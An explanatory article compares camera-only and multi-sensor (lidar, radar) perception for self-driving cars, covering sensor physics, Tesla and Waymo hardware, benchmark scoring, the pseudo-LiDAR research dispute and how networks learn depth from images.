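# Inferring 3D scenes from camera images: can learned perception outperform systems with lidar and radar?

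## How cameras, lidar and radar measure a scene

In robotics, perception turns sensor readings into an estimate of which objects surround a machine, how far away they are, how fast they move and which space is free. Most robots and self-driving cars use some mix of cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras record light. Lidar (short for "light detection and ranging") times the echoes of laser pulses, and radar does something similar with radio waves. Some engineers hold that a neural network, a program that learns its task from examples, can infer the three-dimensional layout of a scene from camera images so well that lidar and radar add little. Others hold that a machine still needs direct measurements of distance and speed, at least where a mistake can kill someone.

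Companies developing self-driving taxis now compete using different sensors. *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing by the US carmaker Tesla with the US securities regulator, describes the company's approach as "a camera-only architecture with neural networks", which it trains on data from its millions of cars. Waymo, the self-driving subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, combines cameras, lidar and radar. Waymo (2026) argues that safe AI needs equally dependable inputs, and that lidar and radar can keep the car's perception working when something limits a camera's view. Here, a camera-only system is one that uses no lidar or radar when it runs, even if its developers used them in training. A multi-sensor system adds lidar, radar or both, and combines the data from its sensors into one estimate, a step engineers call fusion.

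Both companies now carry passengers without a human driver. Waymo reported in February 2026 that it had driven nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles. Tesla opened rides in its two-seat Cybercab to the public in Austin, Texas, in early September 2026, and *Tesla Cybercab Roundup* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that the Cybercab fleet had by then driven one million miles without supervision. A car can therefore drive on cameras alone, at least within one city's service area, but it is still disputed how its errors compare with those of a car that has more sensors.

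### What each sensor records

Each pixel of a camera measures the light that arrives from one direction. In the simplest model of a camera, a point that lies X metres to the side, Y metres up or down and Z metres ahead lands on the image at

u = f·X / Z,  v = f·Y / Z

where f is the focal length of the lens. Doubling X, Y and Z together leaves u and v unchanged. The pixel thus fixes the direction of the point and loses its distance. Leaf Jiang, whose start-up NODAR sells a rival method that triangulates distance from two cameras, gave an example in IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*: an adult at 50 metres can look much like a child at 25.

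Cameras record colour and very fine detail. An 8-megapixel image about 3,840 pixels wide, covering a 120-degree view, has 32 pixels per degree, so neighbouring pixels lie about 5 centimetres apart on a surface 100 metres away. Brake lights, road signs and lane paint convey most of their meaning through colour and pattern, which neither lidar nor radar records in comparable detail.

A lidar emits short laser pulses and times their echoes. An echo that returns after a time t comes from a surface at a distance of c·t / 2, where c is the speed of light and the division by two accounts for the trip out and back. An echo from 100 metres away takes about two thirds of a microsecond. A timing error of one nanosecond shifts the result by 15 centimetres, so accuracy to a few centimetres requires timing to a fraction of a nanosecond. The unit sweeps its pulses across the scene and collects a set of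 3D points, called a point cloud, along with the strength of each echo. It measures nothing between the points, which for a typical long-range automotive unit are about a tenth of a degree apart, or 17 centimetres at 100 metres. Dark surfaces return less light, so manufacturers usually quote a lidar's range for a target that reflects 10% of the light.

Automotive radar usually works at frequencies around 77 gigahertz. The transmitter sends a tone whose frequency rises steadily, and the receiver compares the echo with the tone going out at that moment. The longer the echo has travelled, the further its frequency lags behind, and this difference gives the range. Speed comes from the Doppler shift, the change in frequency that motion toward or away from the radar causes:

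Δf = 2·v·f / c

A car approaching a 77-gigahertz radar at one metre per second raises the frequency of the echo by about 510 hertz, which the receiver detects as a small change from one pulse to the next. Radar therefore measures speed within a fraction of a second, without tracking the object. However, it measures only the part of the speed along the line of sight, so a car crossing at a right angle shows almost no shift.

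Radar is weakest at measuring direction. A resolution of one to two degrees spans 1.7 to 3.5 metres at 100 metres, about the width of a car or a traffic lane. "Imaging" radars, which have many more antennas, reach the finer end of that range. At 100 metres, a pedestrian half a metre wide would cover nine columns of pixels in the camera described above and about three columns of lidar points, but only part of one radar cell. But radio waves pass through fog and spray far more easily than light does.

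Typical figures for current automotive units are as follows.

| | Camera (8 megapixels, 120° view) | Long-range lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures | Brightness and colour by direction | Delay and strength of laser echoes | Delay, frequency shift and strength of radio echoes |
| Angular resolution | About 0.03° | About 0.1° | 1–2° |
| Detail at 100 m | 5 cm | 17 cm | 1.7–3.5 m |
| Reach | No fixed limit; a car at 250 m is about 13 pixels wide | About 200 m for dark targets, 300 m or more for bright ones | 250–300 m |
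| Range error | Measures no range | 2–5 cm | 10–40 cm |
| Speed | Not measured | Not measured by most units | Along the line of sight, to about 0.1 m/s |

### The sensors on Tesla's and Waymo's cars

The Model Y, which Tesla also uses as a taxi, has eight outward-facing cameras, according to the *Cameras* page of Tesla's owner's manual. Two are behind the windshield, one is in each door pillar, one is on each front fender, one is above the front grille and one is above the rear license plate. The Model 3 has seven or eight, because its edition of *Cameras* marks the front-bumper camera "if equipped". Alvarez reports that the Cybercab has eight in the same places as the Model Y. It also has a radar inside the cabin, which gauges the size and weight of passengers so that the airbags can adjust, but nothing on the outside of the car measures distance directly.

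A camera-only car needs accurate measurements of the direction each camera points, because an error of one degree shifts the estimated position of an object 100 metres away by about 1.7 metres. New Teslas calibrate their cameras while driving. According to Tesla, this usually takes 20 to 25 miles, is fastest on straight roads with several clearly marked lanes, and must be repeated after some repairs.

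Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, plus microphones that pick up sirens. The sensors have overlapping views out to 500 metres around the vehicle (Waymo, 2024). The previous generation, on Jaguar cars, had 29 cameras and 5 lidars. The total number of sensors fell by 42%, according to Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver*. Better cameras made part of the reduction possible. Waymo says that covering the surroundings takes fewer of its 17-megapixel cameras than it would 5- or 8-megapixel ones. Although Waymo argues for using many sensors, it has reduced their number while keeping all three types.

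The three types of sensor do different jobs. In Waymo's fifth-generation system, lidars around the car's perimeter locate nearby obstacles precisely, while cameras in similar positions supply the detail that identifies them (Waymo, 2020). In the current system, short-range lidars add accurate distances to the camera images, which matters most for cyclists and opening car doors. Waymo's *A suite of sensors means safer rides, safer roads* reports a range of up to 300 metres in every direction for the long-range lidar.

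### From camera-guided cars to many sensors and back

The first cars to drive themselves for long distances on public roads used cameras. *Seeing Like a Sedan*, Miller's essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, describes how the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns fitted an automated driving system to two Mercedes sedans in 1994. They kept their lane and overtook other cars on European highways at up to 130 kilometres per hour. In 1995 his team made a journey of 1,600 kilometres, 95% of it without human control. Each car had two pairs of forward-facing cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto. Computing power was the main bottleneck, so the software analysed only the most important parts of the image. The system estimated distance from changes in the size or position of objects between frames. This worked for a car that the Mercedes was slowly overtaking but failed for one that suddenly cut in, because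 a usable estimate required several frames.

In the next decade, competitions run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, turned the field toward combining sensors. No vehicle finished the first, a 142-mile desert course in 2004. Carnegie Mellon University's Sandstorm got furthest, at 7.4 miles. A year later Stanford University's Stanley drove 132 miles in just under seven hours and won. It carried five laser scanners, a colour camera and two radar antennas. But Sandstorm had carried the same kinds of sensor, and Miller attributes Stanley's success to software that fused the sensors' readings into one consistent model. The comparison is loose because the teams, vehicles and routes all differed, but processing appears to have mattered more than the choice of sensors. Boss, the Carnegie Mellon car that won the 2007 contest in a mock city, had 11 lidars and 4 radars as well as cameras, a set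 worth more than $250,000. Google hired Sebastian Thrun, Stanley's team leader, to run the self-driving project that became Waymo. Like Waymo, most other developers chose to combine sensors.

Tesla broke with them, encouraged by neural networks that had become far better at recognising objects in images after 2012. At its "Autonomy Day" on April 22, 2019, chief executive Elon Musk called lidar "a fool's errand". Andrej Karpathy, then the company's head of AI, argued that images already contain the information a driver needs, because people drive by sight and road signs and markings are made for human eyes. Musk also predicted that more than a million Teslas would have complete self-driving features by the middle of 2020. That did not happen, and Tesla still had safety monitors in the cars when it began its first taxi service in June 2025.

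In 2019 Tesla's cars still had a forward radar. In May 2021 the company announced that it would omit the radar from Model 3 and Model Y cars built in the United States. Thubron's *Tesla is dropping ultrasonic sensors from new vehicles* dates the same change in the Model S and Model X to 2022. In October 2022 Tesla also began to remove its ultrasonic sensors, which measure short distances with sound. IEEE Spectrum reported Karpathy's claim, based on Tesla's own tests, that the camera-only software outperformed the version with radar. According to Electrek (2022), Tesla limited automatic steering to 75 miles per hour in cars without radar until May 2022.

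In an April 2021 post that Teslarati quoted, Musk argued that a system with two sensors has to choose between them when they disagree, and that cameras deliver "several orders of magnitude more bits/sec than radar (or lidar)". He is largely right about volume. An 8-megapixel camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 240 million pixel values a second, against one or two million points from a typical lidar. But each lidar point includes a distance, which the camera's pixel values do not, so the number of bits does not settle which sensor's data is more useful for locating an obstacle.

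### How researchers score perception

To compare systems, researchers run them on the same recorded drives, in which human annotators have marked the true position of each object. Two collections of such drives are widely used. KITTI, which the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago published in 2012, contains drives in and around Karlsruhe recorded with forward-facing cameras and one lidar. nuScenes, which the company now called Motional published in 2019, contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore. Its cars had six cameras, five radars and a lidar, which together covered all directions, so nuScenes is more useful than KITTI for comparing sensors.

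The task in both is object detection. The system outputs a list of boxes, each with a position, a size, a heading, a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence. The scoring program goes through the boxes from most to least confident, matching each one to a real object or counting it as a false alarm. After each box, it calculates precision, the share of boxes so far that match a real object, and recall, the share of real objects found so far. Average precision (AP) is precision averaged over the whole range of recall, so a system scores well only if it finds most objects and raises few false alarms. The mean AP over all classes is called mAP.

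Detection scores depend heavily on how a benchmark matches predicted boxes to true ones. KITTI uses intersection over union (IoU), which is the volume the two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. For cars, the IoU must be at least 0.7. If a system gets everything right about a 4-metre-long car except its distance, which is off by 0.8 metres, the boxes share 3.2 metres of a combined 4.8-metre length. The IoU is 0.67, so the detection counts as a miss. nuScenes instead uses the distance between the boxes' centres on the ground, and averages the results for thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. The same box fails at 0.5 metres and passes at the other three. Because cameras do not measure distance, KITTI's rule lowers the scores of camera-only systems much more than nuScenes' rule does, and scores from the two datasets are not comparable.

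nuScenes adds a broader measure, the nuScenes detection score (NDS):

NDS = (1/10) · [5·mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, e))]

The sum runs over five average errors e, which the program calculates for matched boxes: position in metres, size, heading in radians, speed in metres per second, and attributes such as whether a car is parked or moving. mAP accounts for half of the score, and each error for a tenth. A system with an mAP of 0.50 and errors of 0.5, 0.25, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 has an NDS of 0.595. A system with an average speed error of one metre per second or more loses the whole tenth for speed, the part of the score where radar's direct measurement can help most.

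Some systems divide space into small cells instead of outputting boxes, and mark each cell as free or occupied, often with a class. The IoU for a class is the number of cells labeled with it in both the system's output and the ground truth, divided by the number labeled with it in either. If a system marks 100 cells as "car", the ground truth has 120, and 80 are in both, the IoU is 80/140, or 0.57. The mIoU is the average over classes, so pedestrians count as much as road surface although they fill far fewer cells. Small position errors lower the score most for thin objects. A pole one cell thick scores zero if the system places it one cell too far away.

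nuScenes scores vehicles only within 50 metres and pedestrians only within 40, but a car travelling at 110 kilometres per hour needs roughly 95 metres to stop. Its scores therefore give little information about performance at the distances where estimating depth from images is hardest. The benchmark also drops any real object whose box contains no lidar or radar point, so a camera-only system gets no credit for detecting an object that only the cameras captured.

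## Why raw sensor data is not yet a model of the scene

Benchmarks score boxes and labelled cells, and no sensor outputs either. Raw sensor data means what a sensor records before any interpretation, such as pixel values or laser returns. A representation is a model of the scene that can answer the questions a task asks. The argument for camera-only driving begins with the difference between the two:

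1. A driver or robot needs to know what surrounds it, where each thing is, which space is free and what is likely to move.
2. Neither pixels nor laser returns state this.
3. Every system, whatever its sensors, must therefore infer it.

Advocates of cameras also argue that the quality of the inference matters more than the choice of sensor. That claim needs separate support, because a system might have to infer much more from one sensor's data than from another's.

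A network can turn images directly into steering commands, which calls into question whether a car needs a model of the scene. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, described such an experiment on the podcast Cheeky Pint. Waymo's researchers took a model that handles images and text and trained it further to output a path for the car instead of words. It drove well in ordinary conditions, but Dolgov said it was orders of magnitude short of what a car without a human driver needs. Waymo's current software also learns to go from sensor data to driving decisions, but the company adds explicit representations of objects, roads, signs and speed limits. These make simulation more efficient and allow safety checks while the car is moving. Even a network without them must react differently when a pedestrian is in the lane, so it has to infer that fact from the pixels in some form, though it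 doesn't produce a description of the scene that an engineer can inspect.

### What a point cloud leaves out

Lidar is the hardest case for the claim that raw sensor data is not yet a model of the scene, because every point in its point cloud already has a position in metres.

A lidar scan can hold more than 100,000 points, but they lie along a limited number of horizontal lines, typically 64 or 128 (Wang, Chao and colleagues, 2018, *Pseudo-LiDAR from Visual Depth Estimation*). Because there are gaps between the points, software must decide whether two neighbouring points belong to one surface or to two separate objects. The points also have no labels to show which ones are part of a car, or which belong to the same car.

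Some lidar points mark places where there is nothing solid. Spray and fog return echoes, and shiny surfaces can redirect a pulse so that an object appears in the wrong place. Waymo (2026) reports that it redesigned how its lidar illuminates a scene and processes the data, partly to avoid distorted points near highly reflective signs. Even "raw" points have already been processed to some extent. The lidar's electronics determine which peaks in the returning light count as echoes, and software corrects for the car's own movement, which at 30 metres per second is 3 metres during a 0.1-second sweep.

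The list of points does not record free space. An echo from 40 metres away implies that the pulse met nothing solid on its way there, but software must trace the pulse from the sensor to its endpoint to mark that space as free. If it stores only the endpoints, an empty patch of road looks the same as a patch that no pulse crossed. A pulse that never returns is ambiguous, because it may have gone into the sky, reached a surface too dark to detect or glanced off a wet road. Space behind the first surface remains unknown. Engineers often record the result in an occupancy grid, whose cells are marked as free, occupied or unknown.

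Software has to compare several lidar sweeps to measure reliably how a distant pedestrian is moving. At 100 metres, the lidar points are 17 centimetres apart, but a pedestrian crossing the view at 1.4 metres per second moves only 14 centimetres in the tenth of a second between sweeps. Radar directly measures speed along the line of sight, but no sensor measures whether a person standing at the kerb is about to step off it.

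The claim therefore holds for the list of needs as a whole, but it is weakest for location, which a lidar point gives almost directly.

### A pedestrian at 100 metres

A pedestrian 0.5 metres wide and 1.7 metres tall, standing 100 metres away, fills an angle of about 0.29 by 0.97 degrees. A lidar with points 0.1 degrees apart in both directions returns

2.9 × 9.7 ≈ 28 points.

A camera with 32 pixels per degree records

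9.2 × 31 ≈ 285 pixels.

Both figures are calculated for a filled rectangle, so the real numbers for a person are somewhat lower. Both also fall with the square of the distance, to about 7 points and 71 pixels at 200 metres.

The camera has ten times as many samples, in colour, but none of them measures distance. A 1.7-metre adult at 100 metres and a 1.2-metre child at 71 metres both appear 31 pixels tall. Even if the software correctly recognises an adult, a height between 1.5 and 1.9 metres would put the person anywhere from 88 to 112 metres away. A network can narrow that range with other cues, such as where the feet meet the road, but the distance is still an estimate.

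Each of the lidar's 28 points fixes the distance to within a few centimetres, whoever the person is. But a shrub or a covered signpost could produce a similar upright cluster, so the points don't establish that the object is a person. The camera's 285 pixels contain far more evidence of what the object is, such as the colour of clothing and the shape of the legs. The remaining inference is mostly about the object's identity with lidar and its location with a camera.

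### Feet beneath a bus

Dolgov told Cheeky Pint that a Waymo car in San Francisco once inferred a pedestrian from even less. A bus had crossed in front of the car and stopped, partly blocking its lane. When the light turned green, the car began to edge around the bus, and its software reported a pedestrian on the far side. The car slowed and steered wider, and a person then walked out from behind the bus.

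Dolgov at first suspected noise or coincidence, because radar cannot pass through the bus's large metal body, and reflections and passengers blocked the cameras' view through its windows. The recordings showed that pulses from the lidars around the car's perimeter had passed beneath the bus and returned a faint, noisy trace of moving feet. From that trace, the software detected a pedestrian and predicted where the person would go.

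Both sides can cite this example. The returns carried no label for a person, and no simple rule would have found one in them. The detection depended mostly on a network that had learned how walking people appear in lidar data, as advocates of processing would predict. But the network needed some trace of the feet, and by Dolgov's account that trace came from lidar. The example does not rule out that a camera could have done the same. Dolgov's explanation concerned the view through the windows, and a camera near the bumper might also have caught the feet under the bus, at least in daylight. Waymo also chose the case because it went well.

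Waymo executive Srikanth Thirumalai presented similar evidence in August 2025, according to Fortune (2025), showing video in which lidar had detected people about to enter the road when the cameras had not. However, software that infers that people are present from only a few points will sometimes brake for people who are not there. Thirumalai acknowledged the general problem in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), saying that even the best AI models "still hallucinate" and that a car gets no chance to refresh a bad answer.

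### Measuring distance and estimating it

The main objection to this argument is that every system must infer something, but some must infer more than others. A lidar's distance formula holds equally for a pedestrian, a fallen ladder or an object nobody has seen before. A camera network estimates distance from patterns in its training data, or from the small shift in an object's position between two cameras' images. With two cameras, the error grows with the square of the distance, whereas a lidar's grows roughly in proportion to it, according to Wang and colleagues. Errors in distance carry over into the system's later inferences, such as whether another car is in the same lane or the next one.

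Defenders of cameras can reply that engineers were too quick to blame distance errors, and that camera systems fell behind because their networks received distance estimates in an unsuitable form. Wang and colleagues at Cornell University argued this in 2018. The dispute that followed is the most direct test of how much of the gap between cameras and lidar comes from the data and how much from the processing.

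### The pseudo-LiDAR dispute

At the time, the best image-only detectors reached an average precision of about 10% on KITTI's moderate-difficulty cars, compared with 66% for a leading lidar system. KITTI grades difficulty by how tall a car appears in the image and how much of it is hidden or cut off.

Wang and colleagues began with pairs of images from two cameras side by side. A neural network matched the images and produced a depth map, an image in which each pixel holds a distance. They then turned each pixel (u, v) with distance z into a 3D point, reversing the camera equations:

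x = (u − c_u)·z / f,  y = (v − c_v)·z / f

Here c_u and c_v are the coordinates of the image centre, and f is in pixels. They called the resulting point cloud "pseudo-LiDAR" and trained existing lidar detectors on it as if a laser had measured it.

Earlier systems had given networks the depth map as an extra layer of the image. Wang and colleagues argued that this suits convolutional networks badly because they apply the same small filter to every patch of neighbouring pixels. Two neighbouring pixels may lie on objects tens of metres apart, and a patch of fixed size may cover the mirror of a near car or the whole of a distant one. To illustrate the first problem, they averaged a depth map over patches 11 pixels wide and converted the result to points, which smeared the cars far beyond their true lengths. They conceded that a trained network would learn better filters than plain averaging,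 so the example does not measure how much the problem affects trained networks.

Their system scored 45.3%, closing 35 of the 56 points between the earlier image-only systems and lidar. They concluded that most of the gap came from the "representation" of the data, meaning the format in which distances reach the network, and not from the data's quality. Representation in this sense is narrower than a finished model of the scene.

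Ma, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Pseudo-LiDAR Representation*, changed only the data format. They kept the same depth estimates, image detections and computed x, y and z values, but stored the three coordinates as layers of an image patch, as a photograph stores red, green and blue, instead of as a point cloud. Accuracy barely changed, so the point cloud was unnecessary. With depth from single images, both versions scored 18.4%. With depth from image pairs, the image version scored 40.1% and the point cloud 39.8%.

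Ma and colleagues then varied the network's input, again with depth from single images. Distance alone gave 3.5%, distance with pixel positions gave 15.7%, and coordinates in metres gave 22.0%. Converting pixels to metres requires only the camera's focal length and image centre, which hardly vary within KITTI. The conversion therefore added almost no new information, but it spared the network from having to learn the geometry.

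Their results also weaken the explanation that the loss of accuracy comes from mixing neighbouring pixels. When they replaced a network that treats each pixel separately with an ordinary convolutional network of similar depth, the score rose from 20.5% to 21.3%. However, their system had already cropped the image to each car and masked the background, which removes much of the mixing that Wang and colleagues had warned about.

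*Overlap between training and test images.* In *Are we Missing Confidence in Pseudo-LiDAR Methods for Monocular 3D Object Detection?*, Simonelli, Rota Bulò and colleagues (2020) made a more damaging criticism of systems that work from a single camera. Researchers usually tuned and compared these systems on 3,769 KITTI validation images. The networks that supplied the depth maps were trained on a different KITTI collection, but it included 1,226 of the same images (32.5%), so they had already trained on the true distances in those images.

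Simonelli and colleagues compared validation scores with scores on KITTI's official test set, whose answers the organisers withhold. They then retrained the depth network on KITTI images taken at least 200 metres from any image in the detection set. The table gives average precision for cars rated moderately difficult to detect.

| Single-camera system | Images used to train the depth network | Validation | Official test |
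|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-LiDAR, from Wang and colleagues | Overlap with validation images | 13.40% | 6.40% |
| PatchNet, from Ma and colleagues | Overlap with validation images | 18.22% | 8.70% |
| Pseudo-LiDAR | Taken at least 200 m away | 9.35% | 6.86% |
| PatchNet | Taken at least 200 m away | 10.55% | 7.42% |

These scores are lower than the figures from Ma and colleagues above partly because they use a stricter way of averaging precision. With overlapping images, PatchNet lost more than half its score on the official test, whereas detectors that work from the image without a depth map typically lose 3 to 5 points. Separating the images geographically reduced PatchNet's loss to about 3 points on moderate cars, but it still lost nearly 10 on easy ones. Simonelli and colleagues suspected that similar-looking streets were part of the cause but could not confirm it. Their own earlier detector,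 which used no depth map, scored 12.2% on the official test, compared with a published 11.1% for PatchNet. Pseudo-LiDAR's apparent lead among single-camera systems had come largely from results on the validation set.

The results from image pairs are more reliable. Wang and colleagues had themselves noticed an overlap in the data for their two-camera depth network and retrained it without the shared images. The results improved, which they attributed to the larger training set. They did not retrain the single-image network and called its scores an upper bound.

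Giving a network metric coordinates does improve its results, without any new sensor. The claim that distance errors account for the smaller part of the gap to lidar has weaker support. When Simonelli and colleagues replaced PatchNet's estimates with true values, one at a time, its score rose from 16.2% to 17.4% with true headings, 19.0% with true sizes, and 41.9% with true distances. Weng and Kitani (2019), in *Monocular 3D Object Detection with Pseudo-LiDAR Point Cloud*, had likewise found single-image point clouds so much noisier than lidar's that object sizes became hard to predict.

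The Cornell group also worked on improving the distance estimates. In *Pseudo-LiDAR++* (2019), they acknowledged a "notable performance gap" to lidar and identified the depth of faraway objects as the main weakness. They adapted the depth network to distant objects and also tried correcting its estimates with a few exact measurements from a cheap, very sparse lidar. That correction improves the system, but it no longer relies on cameras alone. In *End-to-End Pseudo-LiDAR for Image-Based 3D Object Detection* (2020), Qian, Garg and colleagues trained the depth network and the detector together and took first place in KITTI's image-based ranking.

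*Accurate and Real-time Pseudo Lidar Detection* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2022) provides the cleanest comparison, because it tests one detector on point clouds from both lidar and image pairs. The detector scored 72.7% on moderate-difficulty cars with lidar points and between 27.3% and 48.5% with points from image pairs, depending on how the distances were computed and cleaned up. The lowest and highest camera scores both used the same classical matching algorithm, which needs no training and so could not have learned the answers to any test image. Thinning out its points and sharpening its depth map produced the whole 21-point gain, but the best camera result was still 24 points below lidar.

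Most of that remainder reflects how precisely the system places cars. When Meng and colleagues lowered the required overlap between predicted and true boxes from 0.7 to 0.5, the same camera system scored 77.5%, compared with 85.0% for lidar. For a car 4 metres long, the lower threshold allows a distance error of 1.3 metres instead of 0.7, if everything else about the box is right.

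## How a network infers depth from images

The camera system that Meng and colleagues tested trailed lidar mostly because it misplaced cars in depth. A pixel gives only the direction of the surface it shows, so software can place that surface at any distance along that line and still reproduce the photograph exactly. An 8-megapixel image leaves eight million of these distances undetermined, and a large flat print of a street, held in front of the lens, could produce the same pixels as the street. To recover depth, a system needs a second view of the scene or knowledge of what scenes usually look like.

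### Parallax between two cameras

Two cameras mounted side by side record the same point at slightly different positions in their images, an effect called parallax. Suppose both face straight ahead, a distance B apart, and a point lies Z metres ahead and X metres to the side of the left camera. With f as the focal length in pixels, the point appears at

u_left = f·X / Z,  u_right = f·(X − B) / Z

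The difference between the two, d, is the disparity. Subtracting gives d = f·B / Z, so

Z = f·B / d

Software measures d by finding the same detail in both images. If the match is off by δ pixels, Z changes by δ times the slope of this function, which is f·B / d². Replacing d with f·B / Z gives the triangulation error:

ΔZ ≈ Z²·δ / (f·B)

Take f = 2,000 pixels (about 35 pixels per degree in the middle of the image), B = 0.2 metres and δ = 0.25 pixel.

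| Distance | Disparity | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 20 pixels | 0.25 m |
| 50 m | 8 pixels | 1.6 m |
| 100 m | 4 pixels | 6.3 m |

Doubling the distance quadruples the depth error. Placing the cameras 1.2 metres apart would cut the error at 100 metres to about one metre, but a wide mount bends and twists more. If one camera turns by a hundredth of a degree, the disparity shifts by 0.35 pixel, which is more than the matching error assumed here. Matching also fails on blank walls and on repeated patterns such as railings, where several positions fit equally well.

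### Parallax from driving

A single moving camera also gets two views, because the car's motion supplies the baseline. If the camera moves T metres straight ahead, a stationary point that lies u pixels from the centre of the image moves outward by about

Δu ≈ u·T / Z

and the error in distance is roughly Z²·δ / (u·T). This is the formula for two cameras with u·T in place of f·B. Since u is zero straight ahead, a point there does not move at all.

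At 30 metres per second, a car covers 3 metres in a tenth of a second. In that time, a signpost 100 metres ahead and 10 metres to the side, with u = 200, shifts by about 6 pixels, which gives an error of roughly 4 metres. The tail light of a car stopped in the same lane, 100 metres ahead and 0.9 metres off centre, has u = 18 and shifts by only about half a pixel. The formula gives an error of 46 metres, so the estimate is useless. After a full second the shift reaches nearly 8 pixels, but by then the car has covered 30 of the 100 metres. Forward motion therefore gives the least depth information about obstacles directly in the car's path.

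The calculation also assumes the point is stationary. A car ahead that matches the camera's speed keeps the same place and size in the image, just as an infinitely distant object would.

### Cues within a single image

An object H metres tall at distance Z spans f·H / Z pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels, so a network can estimate the distance from the object's typical height. A 10% error in the assumed height produces a 10% error in the estimate at any distance. The percentage error from parallax grows with distance, and for the camera pair above it reaches 10% at 160 metres. Beyond that, an assumed height with a 10% error gives a more accurate estimate than parallax.

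The point where an object touches the ground gives a second estimate of its distance. If the camera is 1.5 metres above a flat road, an object standing on the road 100 metres away touches it 30 pixels below the horizon. An error of one pixel changes the estimate by about 3 metres. Hills cause larger errors. If the road rises by half a metre over that stretch, the contact point is only 20 pixels below the horizon, and a calculation that assumes a flat road gives 150 metres.

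Perspective helps a network infer depth, because a lane looks narrower with distance whether or not the road is flat. A 3.5-metre lane spans 140 pixels at 50 metres and 70 at 100.

Each of these formulas contains a length that the image does not supply: the spacing of the cameras, the distance driven, the height of the object or the camera, or the width of the lane. Without one of them, software can work out that one car is twice as far away as another, but not whether they are at 20 and 40 metres or at 40 and 80. This makes absolute scale the hard part of inferring depth. The focal length of the lens matters too, because doubling it makes a car at 100 metres as tall in the image as a car at 50 metres was before.

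### What a learned prior adds

A network combines these cues without explicit formulas. It learns from training examples which distances usually go with which patterns of pixels, and it uses this prior to estimate depth where the cues are ambiguous.

An adult at 100 metres and a child at 71 metres can appear equally tall. Suppose 95 of every 100 such figures in the training data were adults, and nothing else in the image told them apart. A network trained to minimise average absolute error would output the median, 100 metres, for all of them. A network trained on squared error would output the mean, 98.6 metres, although no figure stood at that distance. Both answers have a small average error but are almost 30 metres wrong for every child. Real images contain more evidence, such as body proportions and the position of the feet, so the network usually relies less on the prior.

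Priors can also fail on ordinary traffic. In *DVGT*, Zuo, Xie and colleagues (2025) examined the mistakes of single-image depth networks before using the networks' output to train a driving model. The networks sometimes mistook the blank side of a truck trailer for sky, or treated the pattern on a flat billboard as having depth.

### Training on lidar distances

The most direct way to teach a network to infer depth is to train it on measured distances. A car records images and lidar together. Software uses the camera equations to project each lidar point into the image, and labels the pixel where it lands with the measured distance Z. The network predicts a distance Ẑ for every pixel, and training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the labels. The simplest loss is the average of |Ẑ − Z| over the labelled pixels.

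Current losses are more elaborate. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VGGT-Ω*, use one that also suits labels from sources other than lidar. In simplified notation, it is

L = Σ [ c·(1 + 1/Z)·|Ẑ − Z| + c·|∇(Ẑ − Z)| − α·log c ]

The factor 1 + 1/Z gives errors on nearby surfaces more weight. The term with ∇, the change from one pixel to the next, penalises errors that vary abruptly, which helps to preserve the shape of surfaces. The network also outputs c, its confidence in each pixel. Lowering c reduces the penalty for an error but increases the last term. If the weighted error on a pixel is e, the loss is smallest at c = α / e, so the network learns to output low confidence where its errors tend to be large.

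Lidar gives depth labels for only a small part of each image. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues, 2026) reports that nuScenes has about 35,000 lidar points per frame, while its six cameras deliver 8.4 million pixels. At most 0.4% of the pixels have a label, and most of those are close to the car. Zuo and colleagues filled the gaps with depth maps from MoGe-2, an existing single-image network. They scaled and shifted the maps to fit the lidar points and discarded the maps that fitted badly. A system trained this way needs no lidar when it runs, but it learns the scale of its distances from lidar.

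### Training on video without lidar

A network can also learn depth by predicting one video frame from another. Monodepth2, which Godard and colleagues published in 2019, is a standard design:

1. One network predicts a distance for every pixel of frame A. Another predicts how the camera moved between frame A and a neighbouring frame B.
2. Software turns each pixel of A into a 3D point, applies the predicted motion and projects the point into B.
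3. It copies the colour it finds there, and so builds a predicted version of A, written Â, out of B's pixels.
4. The loss compares Â with the real frame.

The comparison in Monodepth2 is

L = 0.85·(1 − SSIM(A, Â)) / 2 + 0.15·|A − Â|

where SSIM, the structural similarity index, equals 1 when two small patches have the same brightness, contrast and pattern. A further term discourages jumps in depth where the image has no edge. If a predicted distance is wrong, the software fetches its colour from the wrong place, and the loss usually rises. On a blank wall the wrong place has the same colour, so the network learns little. A car moving at the camera's speed fits the frames best at an infinite distance, and Monodepth2 therefore skips pixels that match better without any shift.

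The loss cannot determine scale. If the networks double every distance and the distance the camera moved, every point still projects to the same pixel in B. Engineers can set the scale from the car's measured motion or the known spacing of its cameras. Otherwise they multiply each depth map by a factor to make its median match the lidar's, which a camera-only car cannot do on the road.

Zuo and colleagues compared these approaches on nuScenes by their average relative error, which is |Ẑ − Z| / Z averaged over the pixels with a lidar distance. Monodepth2 had an error of 29% even after median scaling. SelfOcc, which took its scale from the car's true motion, had 23%. Their own network, DVGT, trained on the labels fitted to lidar, had 13% with no correction.

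### Networks that reconstruct a scene in one pass

Traditional software reconstructs a scene from photographs by matching details between images, solving for the camera positions, triangulating the points, and then refining the positions and points together. DUSt3R, which Shuzhe Wang and colleagues published in 2024, replaced most of this with one network. It takes two photographs from unknown cameras and outputs a 3D point for every pixel of both, in the first camera's coordinates. The camera positions and focal lengths can be calculated from these points. With more than two photographs, DUSt3R needs a separate optimisation to combine the results from different pairs.

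VGGT (2025) removed that step. It takes up to hundreds of images and outputs camera parameters, depth maps and 3D points in one pass. *Depth Anything 3* (2025) presents a related model that outputs two maps for each image, one of depth and one of the direction of each pixel's line of sight. *ScaRF-SLAM* (2026) explains that if the user supplies the camera positions, the model rescales its depth to fit them. A car could get depth in metres this way if the distances between its cameras are known.

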